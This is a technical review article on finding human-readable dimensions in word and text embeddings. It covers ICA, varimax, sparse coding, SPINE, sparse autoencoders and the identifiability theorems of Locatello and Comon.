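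Most don't, however. Musil and Mareček assigned each word to the component on which it had its largest value, positive or negative, and then checked which side of each component its words were on. For about 360 components, more than 70% of the words were on the same side. The other components had fewer words, scattered on both sides. Musil and Mareček suspect that these are mostly noise, because ICA returns as many components as the user asks for even if the data contain fewer factors. In line with this, GPT-3.5 found the intruder more often in directions with more words (a correlation of 0.65).

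Readable components can also be combined. In vectors trained on fiction, the top words on one component included "rumble", "booming" and "roar", and those on another included "cats", "predators" and "rats". When Musil and Mareček multiplied each word's values on the two components, the highest products belonged to "growl", "barking", "purr" and other animal sounds. Multiplying the sound component by a component for doors gave "click", "clang" and "creak". These examples are hand-picked, but they would be hard to produce with axes that had no consistent meaning.

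Yamagiwa and colleagues found the same kind of combination in 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on a small English corpus. They named each axis after its top word. "Ferrari" had high values on the axes for "cars" and "italian", while "kurosawa", the name of a Japanese director, had high values on "film" and "japanese". To test this on more words, they kept only the ten largest values for each word and set the other 290 to zero:

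| Axes | Intruder distance ratio | Analogies, ten values kept (%) | Analogies, all values (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitened, no rotation | 1.04 | 10 | 54 |
| PCA | 1.13 | 13 | 54 |
| Varimax | 1.26 | 18 | 54 |
| ICA | 1.57 | 37 | 54 |

With ten values per word, ICA keeps about two-thirds of the full accuracy, twice as much as varimax. All four sets of vectors are rotations of one another, so every pair of words is equally far apart in each, and the distance ratios in the first column differ only because different words end up at the top of the axes. These ratios measure distances, not human answers, but ICA ranks above PCA on them, as it does in the GPT-3.5 results.

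The gap between varimax and ICA is surprising, since the two should find nearly the same axes when factors have heavy tails. FastICA's lower sensitivity to extreme words may explain it. Part of the gap also came from the amount of computation, because the ratio for ICA was only 1.42 when Yamagiwa and colleagues stopped the algorithm after 100 iterations.

ICA also works on the vectors inside current language models, with some adjustment. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, found that standard FastICA often failed to reach a stable solution on these vectors, and got better results by first scaling every vector to length one. They then drew 50 components at random from each of three models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, and experts labelled 127 of the 150 with high confidence. For each of the 127, a second expert wrote sentences that should or should not activate the component, and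 judged 121 labels to be supported and 6 partly supported. The second expert knew the first label, so this tested the label's accuracy but not whether another expert would independently choose the same one.

Some of these components came from the models' input embeddings, which give each word or piece of a word a fixed vector, as word2vec does. In Qwen, "king" and "queen" share a component that Liu and Han call "Royal". "Queen" also scores high on "Woman, Female" and "Letter Q", but the top five components of "king" include none for men. The components show that the difference between the two words is less simple than the single step from male to female that people often describe. Researchers could find this asymmetry without suspecting it in advance.

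*Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* showed that not every text-embedding model and dataset gives such readable components.

### The same axes in other languages

If ICA finds axes that belong to word meaning, it should find similar ones in other languages. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on fastText vectors for 50,000 words in each of English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. They then used a bilingual dictionary to pair English axes with foreign ones, starting with the pair whose values correlated most strongly across translated words. The best-matched axes were for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants, and meals. Yamagiwa and colleagues conclude that the axes are "nearly universal".

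ICA does find something that the languages share, since its axes resembled each other across languages much more than PCA axes matched in the same way. The comparison with PCA is needed because pairing axes by their correlation would produce some resemblance even between unrelated sets, given the 90,000 possible pairs for each foreign language. It is harder to tell how much of the meaning the shared axes cover.

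Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024) added a significance test in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*. They took the 118 most reproducible components in each of English, Japanese and Chinese, and grouped components from different languages if their values on translated words were more closely related than chance would explain. They found 47 groups containing 120 of the 354 components, so only about a third of the components had a counterpart in another language. Of these groups, 26 included all three languages. One was about fishing, with "boat", "sail" and "buoy" as top words in English and words for "fisherman" and "whaling" in the other two languages.

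Five people who knew all three languages then judged whether the matched axes were similar enough. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far the judges agreed with one another, was 0.364. Li and colleagues take this as fair agreement between the axes and human judgement, but kappa doesn't measure how often the judges approved the matches. The other figures in the paper imply that the yes and no answers split roughly 62 to 38, one way or the other, so the judges accepted at most about 62% of the matches they saw.

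Translation is a stricter test, because it uses all 300 axes at once. After lining up the axes, Yamagiwa and colleagues looked for the nearest word in Spanish, French, German, Italian or Russian to each of 1,500 English words. They compared ICA with two methods that learn a map from about 10,000 translation pairs. One can only rotate the space, and the other, least squares, can also stretch it. The table gives the percentage of correct translations for two collections of fastText vectors, before and after the researchers distorted each language's space with a different random transformation.

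| Method | First collection | First, distorted | Second collection | Second, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 84.7 | 55.3 | 78.9 | 51.4 |
| Learned rotation | 85.0 | 18.7 | 78.4 | 20.2 |
| ICA | 19.5 | 18.6 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| PCA | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

The claim in the paper's summary that ICA "performed comparably to the supervised baselines" holds only for the learned rotation, and only after the distortion. The distortion is a random transformation that stretches the space. Unlike a rotation, ICA can undo the stretching, because whitening gives every direction a variance of 1. Least squares can also undo it and stayed well ahead of ICA in every column.

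The undistorted results are better evidence about universality. The learned rotation's 85% shows that the languages' spaces have nearly the same shape. If ICA had found the same 300 axes in every language, pairing them up should have worked about as well, apart from any harm done by whitening. ICA scored 19% in one collection and 43% in the other. Even 19% is far above chance with 50,000 candidate words, and about twenty times PCA's score, so many axes must correspond across languages, though many must differ. ICA also used the translation pairs to match its axes, so the test needed human knowledge even though finding the axes did not.

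ICA may have done better on the second collection because the vectors themselves were different. Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest instead that the collection's makers had already aligned the languages with each other. This is unlikely, because the random transformations would have destroyed such an alignment, and ICA scored 43.3% both with and without them.

### More concepts than axes

ICA can't return more components than the embedding has dimensions. A 300-dimensional embedding therefore gives at most 300 axes, which can represent somewhat more than 300 concepts if some axes have a meaning at both ends, whereas Oda and colleagues needed thousands of questions to describe texts in detail. Axes can also be combined, so "growl" doesn't need its own axis if there are axes for sounds and animals. But a concept that doesn't match a single axis or a combination of a few stays spread across many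 dimensions.

The training text determines which concepts get an axis, so a user cannot request one for a particular concept, such as "danger". Some of the resulting axes are odd. In the vectors trained on news, Musil and Mareček found separate components for years, basketball scores and percentages, and one for the surnames of famous people called David. They concede that such categories may not be general enough for practical use.

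### What the leftover dependence shows

The name "independent component analysis" promises more than the method can deliver for words. ICA finds the most independent axes that a linear transformation can produce, but they are truly independent only if the vectors really are mixtures of independent factors. Oyama and colleagues measured how much dependence is left. They squared the values on two whitened axes, multiplied the squares for each word and averaged the products over all words:

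$$E(S_i^2S_j^2)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} S_{t,i}^2\,S_{t,j}^2$$

For independent axes the result is 1. It is higher if words far out on one axis also tend to be far out on the other, even when the two axes are uncorrelated.

The value was 1.93 for the pair of axes whose top words include "dishes", "sauce" and "fried" on one and "beer", "ale" and "brewing" on the other. It was 0.99 for the dishes axis paired with one whose top words include "statesman", "astronomer" and "philosopher". The words that add most to a high value usually belong to both topics. They include "ribose" and "deoxyribose" for an axis about DNA and one about acids, and "Demeter" and "Hephaestus" for one about Greece and one about gods.

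Oyama and colleagues tested whether dependence generally goes with related meanings by showing GPT-4o mini the top words of 100 components. For each, they asked which was closer in meaning, the component most dependent on it or one drawn at random from the 30% least dependent on it. The model chose the strongly dependent component 69% of the time and the random one 27% of the time, and was otherwise undecided. When the fifth most dependent component replaced the first, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%, which suggests that the link is real but weakens quickly.

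This much dependence has little effect on which axes ICA finds. The calculation for two factors assumed that $E(s_1^2s_2^2)$, in the middle term, was 1. If it is 1.93 and the terms with odd powers stay near zero, an axis that mixes the factors at 45 degrees gains about 1.4 in excess kurtosis. For two factors each with an excess kurtosis of 20, the mixed axis would then have 11.4 instead of 10, still much lower than 20. ICA can therefore separate "dishes" from "beer" even though the two are related.

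No rotation can remove the dependence altogether, because the concepts themselves are related. Food and drink share vocabulary, for example, and a fruit's type and colour go together. Oyama and colleagues used the remaining dependence to map the 150 most coherent components, joining them into a tree by their strongest links, without any prior information about which topics were related. The map placed "spacecraft", "aircraft" and "ship" next to one another, as it did "license", "windows" and "cpu".

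## The case for sparsity

Sparsity avoids two limitations of ICA. A sparse method can use thousands of features, far more than the embedding has dimensions, and these features may be related to one another. But only a small share of them can be active (non-zero) for any one word.

Part of the argument for sparsity comes from psychology. In feature-norming studies, researchers ask people to list the properties of things that words name. As Subramanian and colleagues point out, people name a few characteristic properties for each word, and different words have few of these in common. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its erratic weather and large bridges, but not that it lacks the Statue of Liberty. If a word's vector also had a few positive values and zeros everywhere else, its dimensions might correspond to the properties people name.

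This is only an analogy. Word vectors also contain information that nobody would list, such as word frequency. The ICA results are more direct evidence. Most of Musil and Mareček's components had a meaning in only one direction, which supports ruling out negative values. Yamagiwa and colleagues found heavy tails on most axes, as one would expect if each concept applies to few words.

### Sparse coding

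Sparse coding rebuilds a word's vector as a weighted sum of feature directions. When there are more directions than dimensions, as in POLAR, many sets of weights give the same vector. POLAR uses the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which tends to spread a word over many axes.

Suppose a word's vector, (1, 1), is written as a weighted sum of three directions of length one: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). Minimising the sum of the squared weights gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71, so all three directions are active. Minimising the sum of their absolute values gives 0, 0 and 1.41, so only the third direction is active. Sparse coding therefore penalises the sum of absolute values.

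In 2012, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell introduced non-negative sparse embedding, which splits a table of word co-occurrences into sparse factors without negative values. This requires the table. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, started from finished word vectors instead, so their method works on any embedding. They minimise

$$\sum_i\left(\lVert x_i-Da_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert a_i\rVert_1\right)+\tau\lVert D\rVert^2$$

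where $x_i$ is a word's original vector, $a_i$ is its new sparse vector and the columns of $D$ are the feature directions. The first term is the error in rebuilding the word. The second is the sum of absolute values, weighted by $\lambda$. The third keeps the directions short, because otherwise the program could avoid the second penalty by making the directions longer and the weights smaller.

Faruqui and colleagues converted 300-dimensional GloVe vectors into vectors with 3,000 new dimensions, in which 91% of the values were zero. Each word still had about 270 non-zero values, almost as many as before and far more than the number of properties a person would list for it.

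In a word intrusion test on four embeddings, three judges picked out the word that didn't belong 57% of the time for the original vectors and 71% of the time for the sparse ones. The test used a version of the sparse vectors that allows negative values, and covered only the 25 dimensions with the largest variance in each embedding. The sparse vectors also scored an average of 4.2 points higher in tests of classification and word similarity.

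A reader still has to work out what each of the 3,000 dimensions means. *Word Equations* avoids this by using other words and grammatical markers as the dimensions, so nearly all of them have names from the start. "Carbon" is 0.79 times "nitrogen", plus 0.3 times "fossil", plus 0.13 times "wood", and so on for 20 terms. But the names can mislead, since one of those terms is −0.21 times the marker for nouns, even though "carbon" is a noun.

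### How SPINE works

SPINE, by Subramanian and colleagues, uses a small neural network called an autoencoder. An encoder turns the 300 numbers of a GloVe or word2vec vector into 1,000, and a decoder approximately rebuilds the original 300 from them. After training, the encoder's 1,000 numbers are the word's new vector.

The encoder computes each of the 1,000 values by taking a weighted sum of the original numbers and adding a constant. It then replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. This function, a capped ReLU, rules out negative values and allows exact zeros. It also gives every dimension the same scale, on which 1 means fully active.

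The network minimises the sum of three losses:

- The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between a word's original vector and the rebuilt one. During training, the program adds random noise to the input, which made the new vectors 6% sparser for a similar loss.
- The average sparsity loss is $\sum_h \max(0,\rho_h-0.15)^2$, where $\rho_h$ is the average value of dimension $h$ over all words. It penalises any dimension whose average is above 0.15.
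- The partial sparsity loss adds up $z(1-z)$ over a word's 1,000 values $z$, then averages over all words. It is 0 for a value of 0 or 1 and largest for a value of 0.5, so it pushes values towards one end or the other.

Neither sparsity loss would be enough alone. The table shows both losses for one dimension and a vocabulary of 20 words.

| Values on the dimension | Average | Average sparsity loss | Partial sparsity loss |
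|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 words at 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Ten words at 1, ten at 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Three words at 1, 17 at 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

Of these arrangements, only the last, in which the dimension picks out a small group of words, avoids both penalties. A dimension that is zero for every word would also avoid them, so the reconstruction loss is needed to keep dimensions in use.

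The usual penalty on absolute values does not depend on how the active values are distributed across dimensions. Suppose there are two dimensions and each word is active on one of them. The penalty is the same whether all the words are active on the first dimension or half are active on each. SPINE's average sparsity loss is about three times as high in the first case (0.72 against 0.25), so it encourages the network to divide the words among the dimensions.

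SPINE's vectors aren't extremely sparse either. If every value were 0 or 1, an average of 0.15 would mean about 150 active dimensions per word.

### Whether people can read SPINE's dimensions

Subramanian and colleagues trained SPINE on 15,000 frequent words and ran the word intrusion test on 300 of the 1,000 dimensions, with three judges for each. The table shows how often the judges picked the intruder.

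| Starting vectors | Original | Faruqui and colleagues' method | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

The scores for the original vectors are close to the 20% expected from guessing, so the improvement is very large. All three judges also agreed on an answer for nearly half of the SPINE questions, compared with about a fifth of those for the original vectors. This is strong evidence that people can recognise the top words of most SPINE dimensions as a group, even though SPINE used no hand-labelled words.

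The dimensions can also separate the senses of a word. For "remote", the top words in one of the strongest dimensions include "villages", "hamlet" and "huts", while those in another include "button", "click" and "keyboard". Liao and colleagues needed labels to separate the senses of "mouse" in a similar way.

The comparison with the older sparse method is less fair. Subramanian and colleagues used the settings that Faruqui and colleagues had chosen for performance on word similarity, but with 1,000 dimensions instead of the recommended 3,000. But they tuned SPINE to maximise an automatic score for how well a dimension's top words go together. This score requires no attribute labels, but it is known to correlate with human judgements of coherence, which the intrusion test measures. The older method also did much worse here than in Faruqui and colleagues' own test, no doubt partly because that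 test used only the dimensions with the largest variance.

Samadi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain*, compared the methods more fairly. They trained word vectors on medical papers and tuned both methods for coherence, which they measured on terms they chose to represent medical groups. They then applied Şenel and colleagues' category score, using 93 groups from a medical dictionary. Starting from GloVe, SPINE scored 18.1, the older method 9.9 and the original vectors 8.6. Starting from word2vec, the scores were 16.7, 12.3 and 9.6. SPINE's lead therefore doesn't come only from tuning, although both methods again had 1,000 dimensions.

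SPINE loses some information about which words are similar. In Subramanian and colleagues' test, the correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 0.67 to 0.65 for GloVe and from 0.68 to 0.63 for word2vec. In one of Samadi and colleagues' medical tests, it fell from 0.56 to 0.44 for word2vec, while the older sparse method raised it to 0.60.

SPINE harmed classification less. With GloVe, it improved results on all six of Subramanian and colleagues' classification tasks, including question type, where accuracy rose from 82.8% to 88.2%. With word2vec, it improved three and worsened three. Subramanian and colleagues think that sparse features help because they represent a word's important properties directly. SPINE also gave the classifiers 1,000 numbers per word instead of 300, which may explain some of the gain.

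### From words to whole texts

Most recent work in this line uses embeddings of whole texts, such as sentences, passages and abstracts, rather than words. The same method works because an embedding model represents each text as a single list of numbers, as word2vec does for each word. But a text often covers several topics, so a short list of active features may suit texts better than words. Good results for texts are therefore only indirect evidence about word vectors.

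*Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) analyses a passage about prices and incomes in the 1960s. The passage's strongest feature, with a value of 5.80, has the description "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960". Weaker features, with values between 1.35 and 1.62, concern income, salary trends, and the culture and fashion of the 1960s and 1970s.

Researchers expect to find many such features because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. The features then interfere with one another, but the interference stays small as long as few are active at once. If the hypothesis is right, no rotation can give every feature its own axis.

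A sparse autoencoder (SAE) of the now common top-k type works like this:

1. It multiplies the text's vector by a matrix and adds constants, which gives one value for each of several thousand features.
2. It keeps the $k$ largest values, often 32, and sets all the others to zero.
3. It multiplies each remaining value by its feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild the original vector.

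During training, the program adjusts the matrix, the constants and the directions to make the rebuilt vectors as close as possible to the originals.

The second step replaces the penalty on absolute values with the top-k rule, because the penalty shrinks the active features as well as removing the inactive ones. If one feature alone should have the value $x$, the value $a$ that minimises $(x-a)^2+\lambda|a|$ is $x-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=1$, a true value of 2 becomes 1.5. The top-k rule limits how many features are active without penalising their size.

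Some features may become inactive for all text. To revive these dead features, researchers usually add a second loss that trains them to reconstruct the error left by the active features.

### Naming the features of scientific abstracts

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, were among the first to apply SAEs to text embeddings. They used an OpenAI model to embed about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts, and trained separate SAEs for the two fields. Their three main versions had 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 features, with 16, 32 and 64 active per abstract.

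GPT-4o then read, for each feature, the five abstracts with the highest values and some for which the feature was inactive, and wrote a label. GPT-4o mini received the label and six new abstracts, three with the feature active and three with it inactive, and rated its confidence that the feature was active in each on a scale from −1 to +1. The median correlation between these predictions and the truth was between 0.65 and 0.71 in computer science, depending on the version, and between 0.85 and 0.98 in astronomy.

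So the labels are usually at least partly right about when a feature is active, and in astronomy they are very accurate by this measure. But the test is easy. O'Neill and colleagues drew the inactive abstracts at random, so a loose label could score as well as a precise one. The scores of single features are also unreliable because each is based on only six abstracts, though this matters less for the medians.

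A person compiling a list of topics might well leave out some of the features. Besides "Cosmic Microwave Background" and "X-ray reflection spectra", the astronomy SAE found "Critique or refutation of theories". The top abstracts for that feature include one about string theory and one about black holes as dark matter, which have little else in common. Another feature responds to humorous writing.

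O'Neill and colleagues also found groups, typically of five to seven features, in which one broad feature tends to be active along with several narrower ones. Training an SAE does not require its features to be independent, so these groups are not a failure.

To test whether the features can be used to control a search, O'Neill and colleagues set one of a query's active features to zero, raised an unrelated one and searched again. A language model compared the old and new results and tried to identify the changed features. When the new query had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the old one, the language model was about 20% more accurate than when another model had rewritten the query in words. A feature's direction therefore has roughly the effect its label suggests, at least for the features with the best labels, which were the only ones tested.

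### Readable features or faithful ones

The user of an SAE must choose how many features it has and how many can be active at once. Both choices affect the error in reconstructing the original vector. The table gives this error for O'Neill and colleagues' astronomy abstracts, as a percentage of the error from always guessing the average vector.

| Active features per abstract | 3,072 features in all | 6,144 | 12,288 |
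|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22.6 | 21.3 | 19.6 |
| 32 | 18.2 | 16.0 | 15.2 |
| 64 | 14.2 | 12.6 | 11.5 |
| 128 | 11.1 | 10.5 | 9.4 |

Quadrupling the total number of features reduces the error by 14% to 19%, while quadrupling the number that can be active reduces it by 35% to 41%. Shin and Kim also gained little from extra features in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They trained SAEs on 3.8 million Wikipedia sentences, with 32 features active per sentence, and tripling the total from 4,096 to 12,288 raised the share of variance explained only from 91.4% to 92.6%.

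Making an SAE less sparse is therefore the most effective way to make it more faithful, but it also makes the features harder to read. Park, Kim and Ko measured both effects on 8.8 million passages from a search dataset. To measure readability, they showed GPT-4.1 mini nine passages that strongly activate a feature and one random passage that doesn't, and asked it to pick the random one. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The search score in the table is higher when a relevant passage appears nearer the top of the results.

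| Active features per passage | Reconstruction error (%) | Search score (0.411 for original vectors) | Outsider found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 19.0 | 0.328 | 85.9 |
| 48 | 16.4 | 0.338 | 82.9 |
| 64 | 14.6 | 0.347 | 80.8 |
| 128 | 10.7 | 0.371 | 76.4 |

The SAE's features are most readable when 32 are active, but it then loses a fifth of the search score. With 128 active, it loses only a tenth, but the language model misses the outsider almost a quarter of the time. This is probably because the SAE uses some of the extra active features for small details that improve the reconstruction but don't form a topic. A reader would also have to go through 128 descriptions to understand one passage.

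Even the most readable version keeps enough information for people to recognise a text. Park, Kim and Ko gave human annotators the descriptions and values of one passage's features and asked them to pick that passage out of ten. They succeeded 94.3% of the time. The other nine passages were random, so the descriptions only had to convey roughly what the passage was about.

The effect of the total number of features on readability is less clear. Subramanian and colleagues found that SPINE's dimensions were more readable when there were 2,000 or more dimensions and less readable when there were 500. O'Neill and colleagues, by contrast, report better label scores for smaller SAEs, and suggest that broad features are easier to name. But their smaller SAEs also had fewer active features, and Park, Kim and Ko's results show that this alone can improve readability. The two teams also measured different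 things. A narrow group of top words can be easy to recognise even when the feature's exact limits are hard to describe in a label.

Too many features would defeat the purpose. Subramanian and colleagues note that an embedding could have one dimension for every word in the vocabulary. Each word would then have a single active value and every dimension would be clear, but the vectors would no longer show that a goose is like a duck. It would also satisfy both aims of sparse coding, since one active feature would rebuild each word's vector exactly. Words have to share features only because there are fewer features than words, so a sparse method depends on someone choosing a suitable number of features. Larger SAEs also tend to split a broad feature into narrower ones.

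The settings with the highest coherence reconstructed the vectors badly and did poorly on other tasks. Subramanian and colleagues therefore set a limit on the reconstruction loss and chose the most coherent settings within it.

A sparse feature doesn't necessarily correspond to a meaning. One of Shin and Kim's features is active for sentences about the football club Ajax, a ship called Ajax and the Greek hero Ajax. Another is active for both "Rosetta", translation software, and "Rosemont Elementary", a school. Both features are sparse, and the pattern in their top sentences is easy to recognise, but it is a pattern of spelling. Shin and Kim also found features for the number 21 and for sentences beginning with "There is". They don't report how common such features are.

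### Thousands of features for analysing documents

The training data can affect which features an SAE learns. *Xetrieval* (2026), for example, trains a search model's SAE partly on texts that a language model wrote about the documents from three perspectives. The more varied wording is meant to make the features more interpretable.

A bigger change is to replace the finished text embedding with one built from a language model's internal vectors. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, for a data-analysis toolkit they first released in December 2025. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, processes a document and produces an internal vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). An existing SAE with 65,536 features converts each vector into feature values. For each feature, the toolkit keeps the highest value in the document.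 The result is one long vector per document, and language models have already written descriptions for 61,521 of its dimensions.

This lets a user choose concepts after training without labelling anything. To sort 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems by style of reasoning, Jiang and colleagues searched the feature descriptions for "step by step reasoning" and kept only the 500 closest features. One group contained solutions with words like "First" and "Then", another contained solutions with "so" and "since", and a third contained direct calculations. Ordinary text embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as money or time, even when the embedding model was instructed to focus on reasoning.

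The groups were not very well defined, though. When a language model assigned solutions to groups using only the groups' descriptions, its assignments matched the original grouping for 55% to 75% of the solutions, depending on the group. For two of the three groups from ordinary embeddings, more than 90% matched.

The toolkit did better at finding differences between collections of texts. Jiang and colleagues compared how often each feature was active in answers from xAI's Grok 4 and in answers from nine other models. The features suggested that Grok 4 more often clarifies ambiguous questions, and a language model that checked the answers found a difference of 20 percentage points. Using language models to look for such differences directly was two to eight times as expensive and found smaller ones. In tests where the true differences were known, the top features matched them fairly well,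 scoring 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tone on a scale where 1 means the same and 0.5 means related.

It can also find patterns that nobody was looking for. In the training data of Tulu 3, another language model, features for mathematics and lists in the questions tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the answers, because many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues then tested Tulu 3 and found that it had learned to use the phrase, sometimes even in answers to programming questions. Someone listing attributes in advance would probably not have thought of this one.

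The ready-made descriptions were not always good enough, so before comparing models, Jiang and colleagues had a language model write new ones for the 200 features with the largest differences. They warn that the features depend on the SAE's training data, in this case conversations with chatbots. In searches for documents with a given property, the toolkit worked best on similar material, such as chatbot answers. It also costs more to run than an ordinary embedding model, and its vectors are not designed to measure similarity.

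Another drawback of training an SAE on single tokens is that rebuilding a token's vector rewards features for wording and formatting as much as features for meaning. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to "wait". It is active when someone uses the word to reconsider a plan, but also for "Please wait by the entrance", and it misses people who change their plans without using the word.

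They therefore averaged the internal vectors of Qwen 3.5 9B, an Alibaba model, over stretches of 32 to 512 tokens before training the SAE. Every version had 65,536 features, with an average of 128 active at a time, and was trained on the same text. To see how many features had a meaning, they drew 1,000 at random from each version and looked at ten texts that strongly activated each one. A feature passed if at least six of the ten texts shared a concept that a simple rule about phrases or punctuation couldn't explain. With averaging, 34.8% of the features passed, compared with 17.2% with token-level training.

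Another version changes the task as well as the input. Its SAE takes one stretch of text and predicts the average vector of a neighbouring stretch from the same document. Neighbouring passages usually share a subject but not their exact wording, so features for the subject are more useful for this task. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested it by using one passage to search for the other from the same document when the two had few words in common. The right passage was among the first five results 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE.

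The task an SAE is trained on can therefore matter as much as sparsity. At the same level of sparsity, averaging doubled the share of features with a clear meaning, but nearly two-thirds of the features still failed the test.

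## Whether the data alone can fix the factors

People who use independence or sparsity to choose axes hope to recover factors already in the data. Factors are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them up to order, sign and scale. If they aren't, two people can apply the same method to the same word vectors, get different dimensions, and have no way to tell whose are right.

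### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can recover independent factors from observations alone, without assumptions about how the factors produce the observations. The theorem has three premises:

- There are at least two factors. They are statistically independent, and each has a probability density, so its values spread over a range instead of piling up on single points.
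- Some process turns the factors into observations, such as images or word vectors. It can be any function, however complicated.
- The method sees only the observations, never the factors.

There are therefore infinitely many rival sets of factors. Each has the same distribution as the true set and, through a suitable process, produces exactly the same observations, even though every rival factor depends on every true factor. A representation that separates the true factors therefore mixes the rival ones, and vice versa. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that this result holds even with infinitely many observations, so more data would not help.

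The simplest case is a rotated Gaussian. Suppose that words have two independent factors, size ($s_1$) and danger ($s_2$), and that both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

$$t_1=\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad t_2=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt2}$$

are also independent and follow the same bell curve. If a word's vector is $s_1a+s_2b$, for some directions $a$ and $b$, it also equals

$$t_1\,\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}+t_2\,\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

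The words form a round cloud when plotted by size and danger. The cloud looks the same from every angle, so the vectors give no reason to choose "size" over "size plus danger" as an axis.

Other distributions don't form a round cloud, but a function that bends the space can turn them into one. The proof does this in four steps:

1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile.
2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of a bell curve.
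3. Rotate.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

An item at the 90th percentile on the first true factor and the 50th on the second has bell-curve values of 1.28 and 0. The rotation above turns these into 0.91 and 0.91, which puts the item at the 82nd percentile on both rival factors. If only the first true factor then drops to the 50th percentile, both rival factors drop to the 50th.

### Twelve thousand image models

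Real data may have structure that the theorem ignores, so Locatello and colleagues also tested whether existing methods work in practice. They used six methods to train variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers (here, ten) and rebuild it from them. Most of the methods add a penalty meant to make the numbers independent. The researchers trained each method with six penalty strengths and 50 random starts on each of seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. The images showed simple objects with known properties, such as shape, size and position, so the researchers could compare the dimensions with the true factors.

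The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The other 41% came from the random start, so a run with a bad setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels. Label-free measures, such as how well a model rebuilt its images, had no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. The researchers also tried reusing the settings that had scored best on one dataset, which still required labels for that dataset. On another dataset, these settings did at least as well as a random choice only 59% of the time, and 55% of the time when the disentanglement score also changed.

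Matthey, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, found a way to select models without labels. They trained models with each setting from 50 random starts and ranked each model by how closely its dimensions matched those of other runs with the same setting, ignoring order and sign. They expected models that separate the factors to resemble one another more than entangled models do. In a study of 5,400 models, this ranking worked about as well as rankings that used labels.

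This is good evidence that people can pick good image models without labels. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the models have built-in assumptions. Matthey and colleagues explain that details of how variational autoencoders work make them behave like PCA near each image, which favours certain axes. They warn that agreement between runs may not indicate disentanglement in other kinds of models.

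*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) explicitly assumes a similar property, that small changes in different factors move the observation in perpendicular directions. It proves that independent factors are identifiable under this assumption. The paper presents this as a challenge to the impossibility theorem, but the two results are compatible because the theorem places no such restriction on the process that generates the data.

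### What carries over to word vectors

The Gaussian case applies fully to word vectors. If the factors behind them were Gaussian, no amount of text would solve the rotation problem that word2vec and GloVe already have.

The rest of the theorem applies less directly. For non-Gaussian factors, the alternatives it describes are nonlinear functions of the true ones, but ICA and varimax use only linear maps. If word vectors really are weighted sums of independent, non-Gaussian factors, a linear method can't produce those alternatives.

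The theorem assumes that each factor has a density, which excludes many of the concepts people want. "Is an animal" has only two values, and a sparse feature is exactly zero for most words, so neither has a density. The theorem also covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

The experiment mainly shows that the random start can affect the results. Locatello and colleagues could measure this effect because they knew the factors behind every image. Nobody has a list of the factors behind English words, so a user of word vectors can only compare runs with each other.

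### What ICA and varimax assume

In 1994, Pierre Comon proved that independent factors are identifiable if the observations are linear mixtures of them, the mixing is invertible and at most one factor is Gaussian. The limit is one because two Gaussian factors can be rotated into each other, as size and danger were. The mixing can include stretching, so the result also covers the invertible maps that training word2vec and GloVe leaves undetermined.

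Rohe and Zeng explain the role of the Gaussian with James Clerk Maxwell's 1860 theorem that, among distributions of independent variables, only the Gaussian looks the same after every rotation. They prove that varimax, applied to the principal components, finds the true factors if these are independent and all have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

Sparse factors meet the second condition automatically. Rohe and Zeng show that a factor has heavy tails if it is zero for more than five-sixths of the words, whatever its other values are (as long as they aren't all zero too). For a yes-or-no concept that is true of a share $p$ of the vocabulary, the exact condition is

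$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-3>3,$$

which holds when $p$ is below about 21% or above about 79%. "Animal" passes easily. "Noun" may not, because it applies to a large part of the vocabulary. Varimax could then choose the wrong axes where ICA finds the right ones, as in the four-word example.

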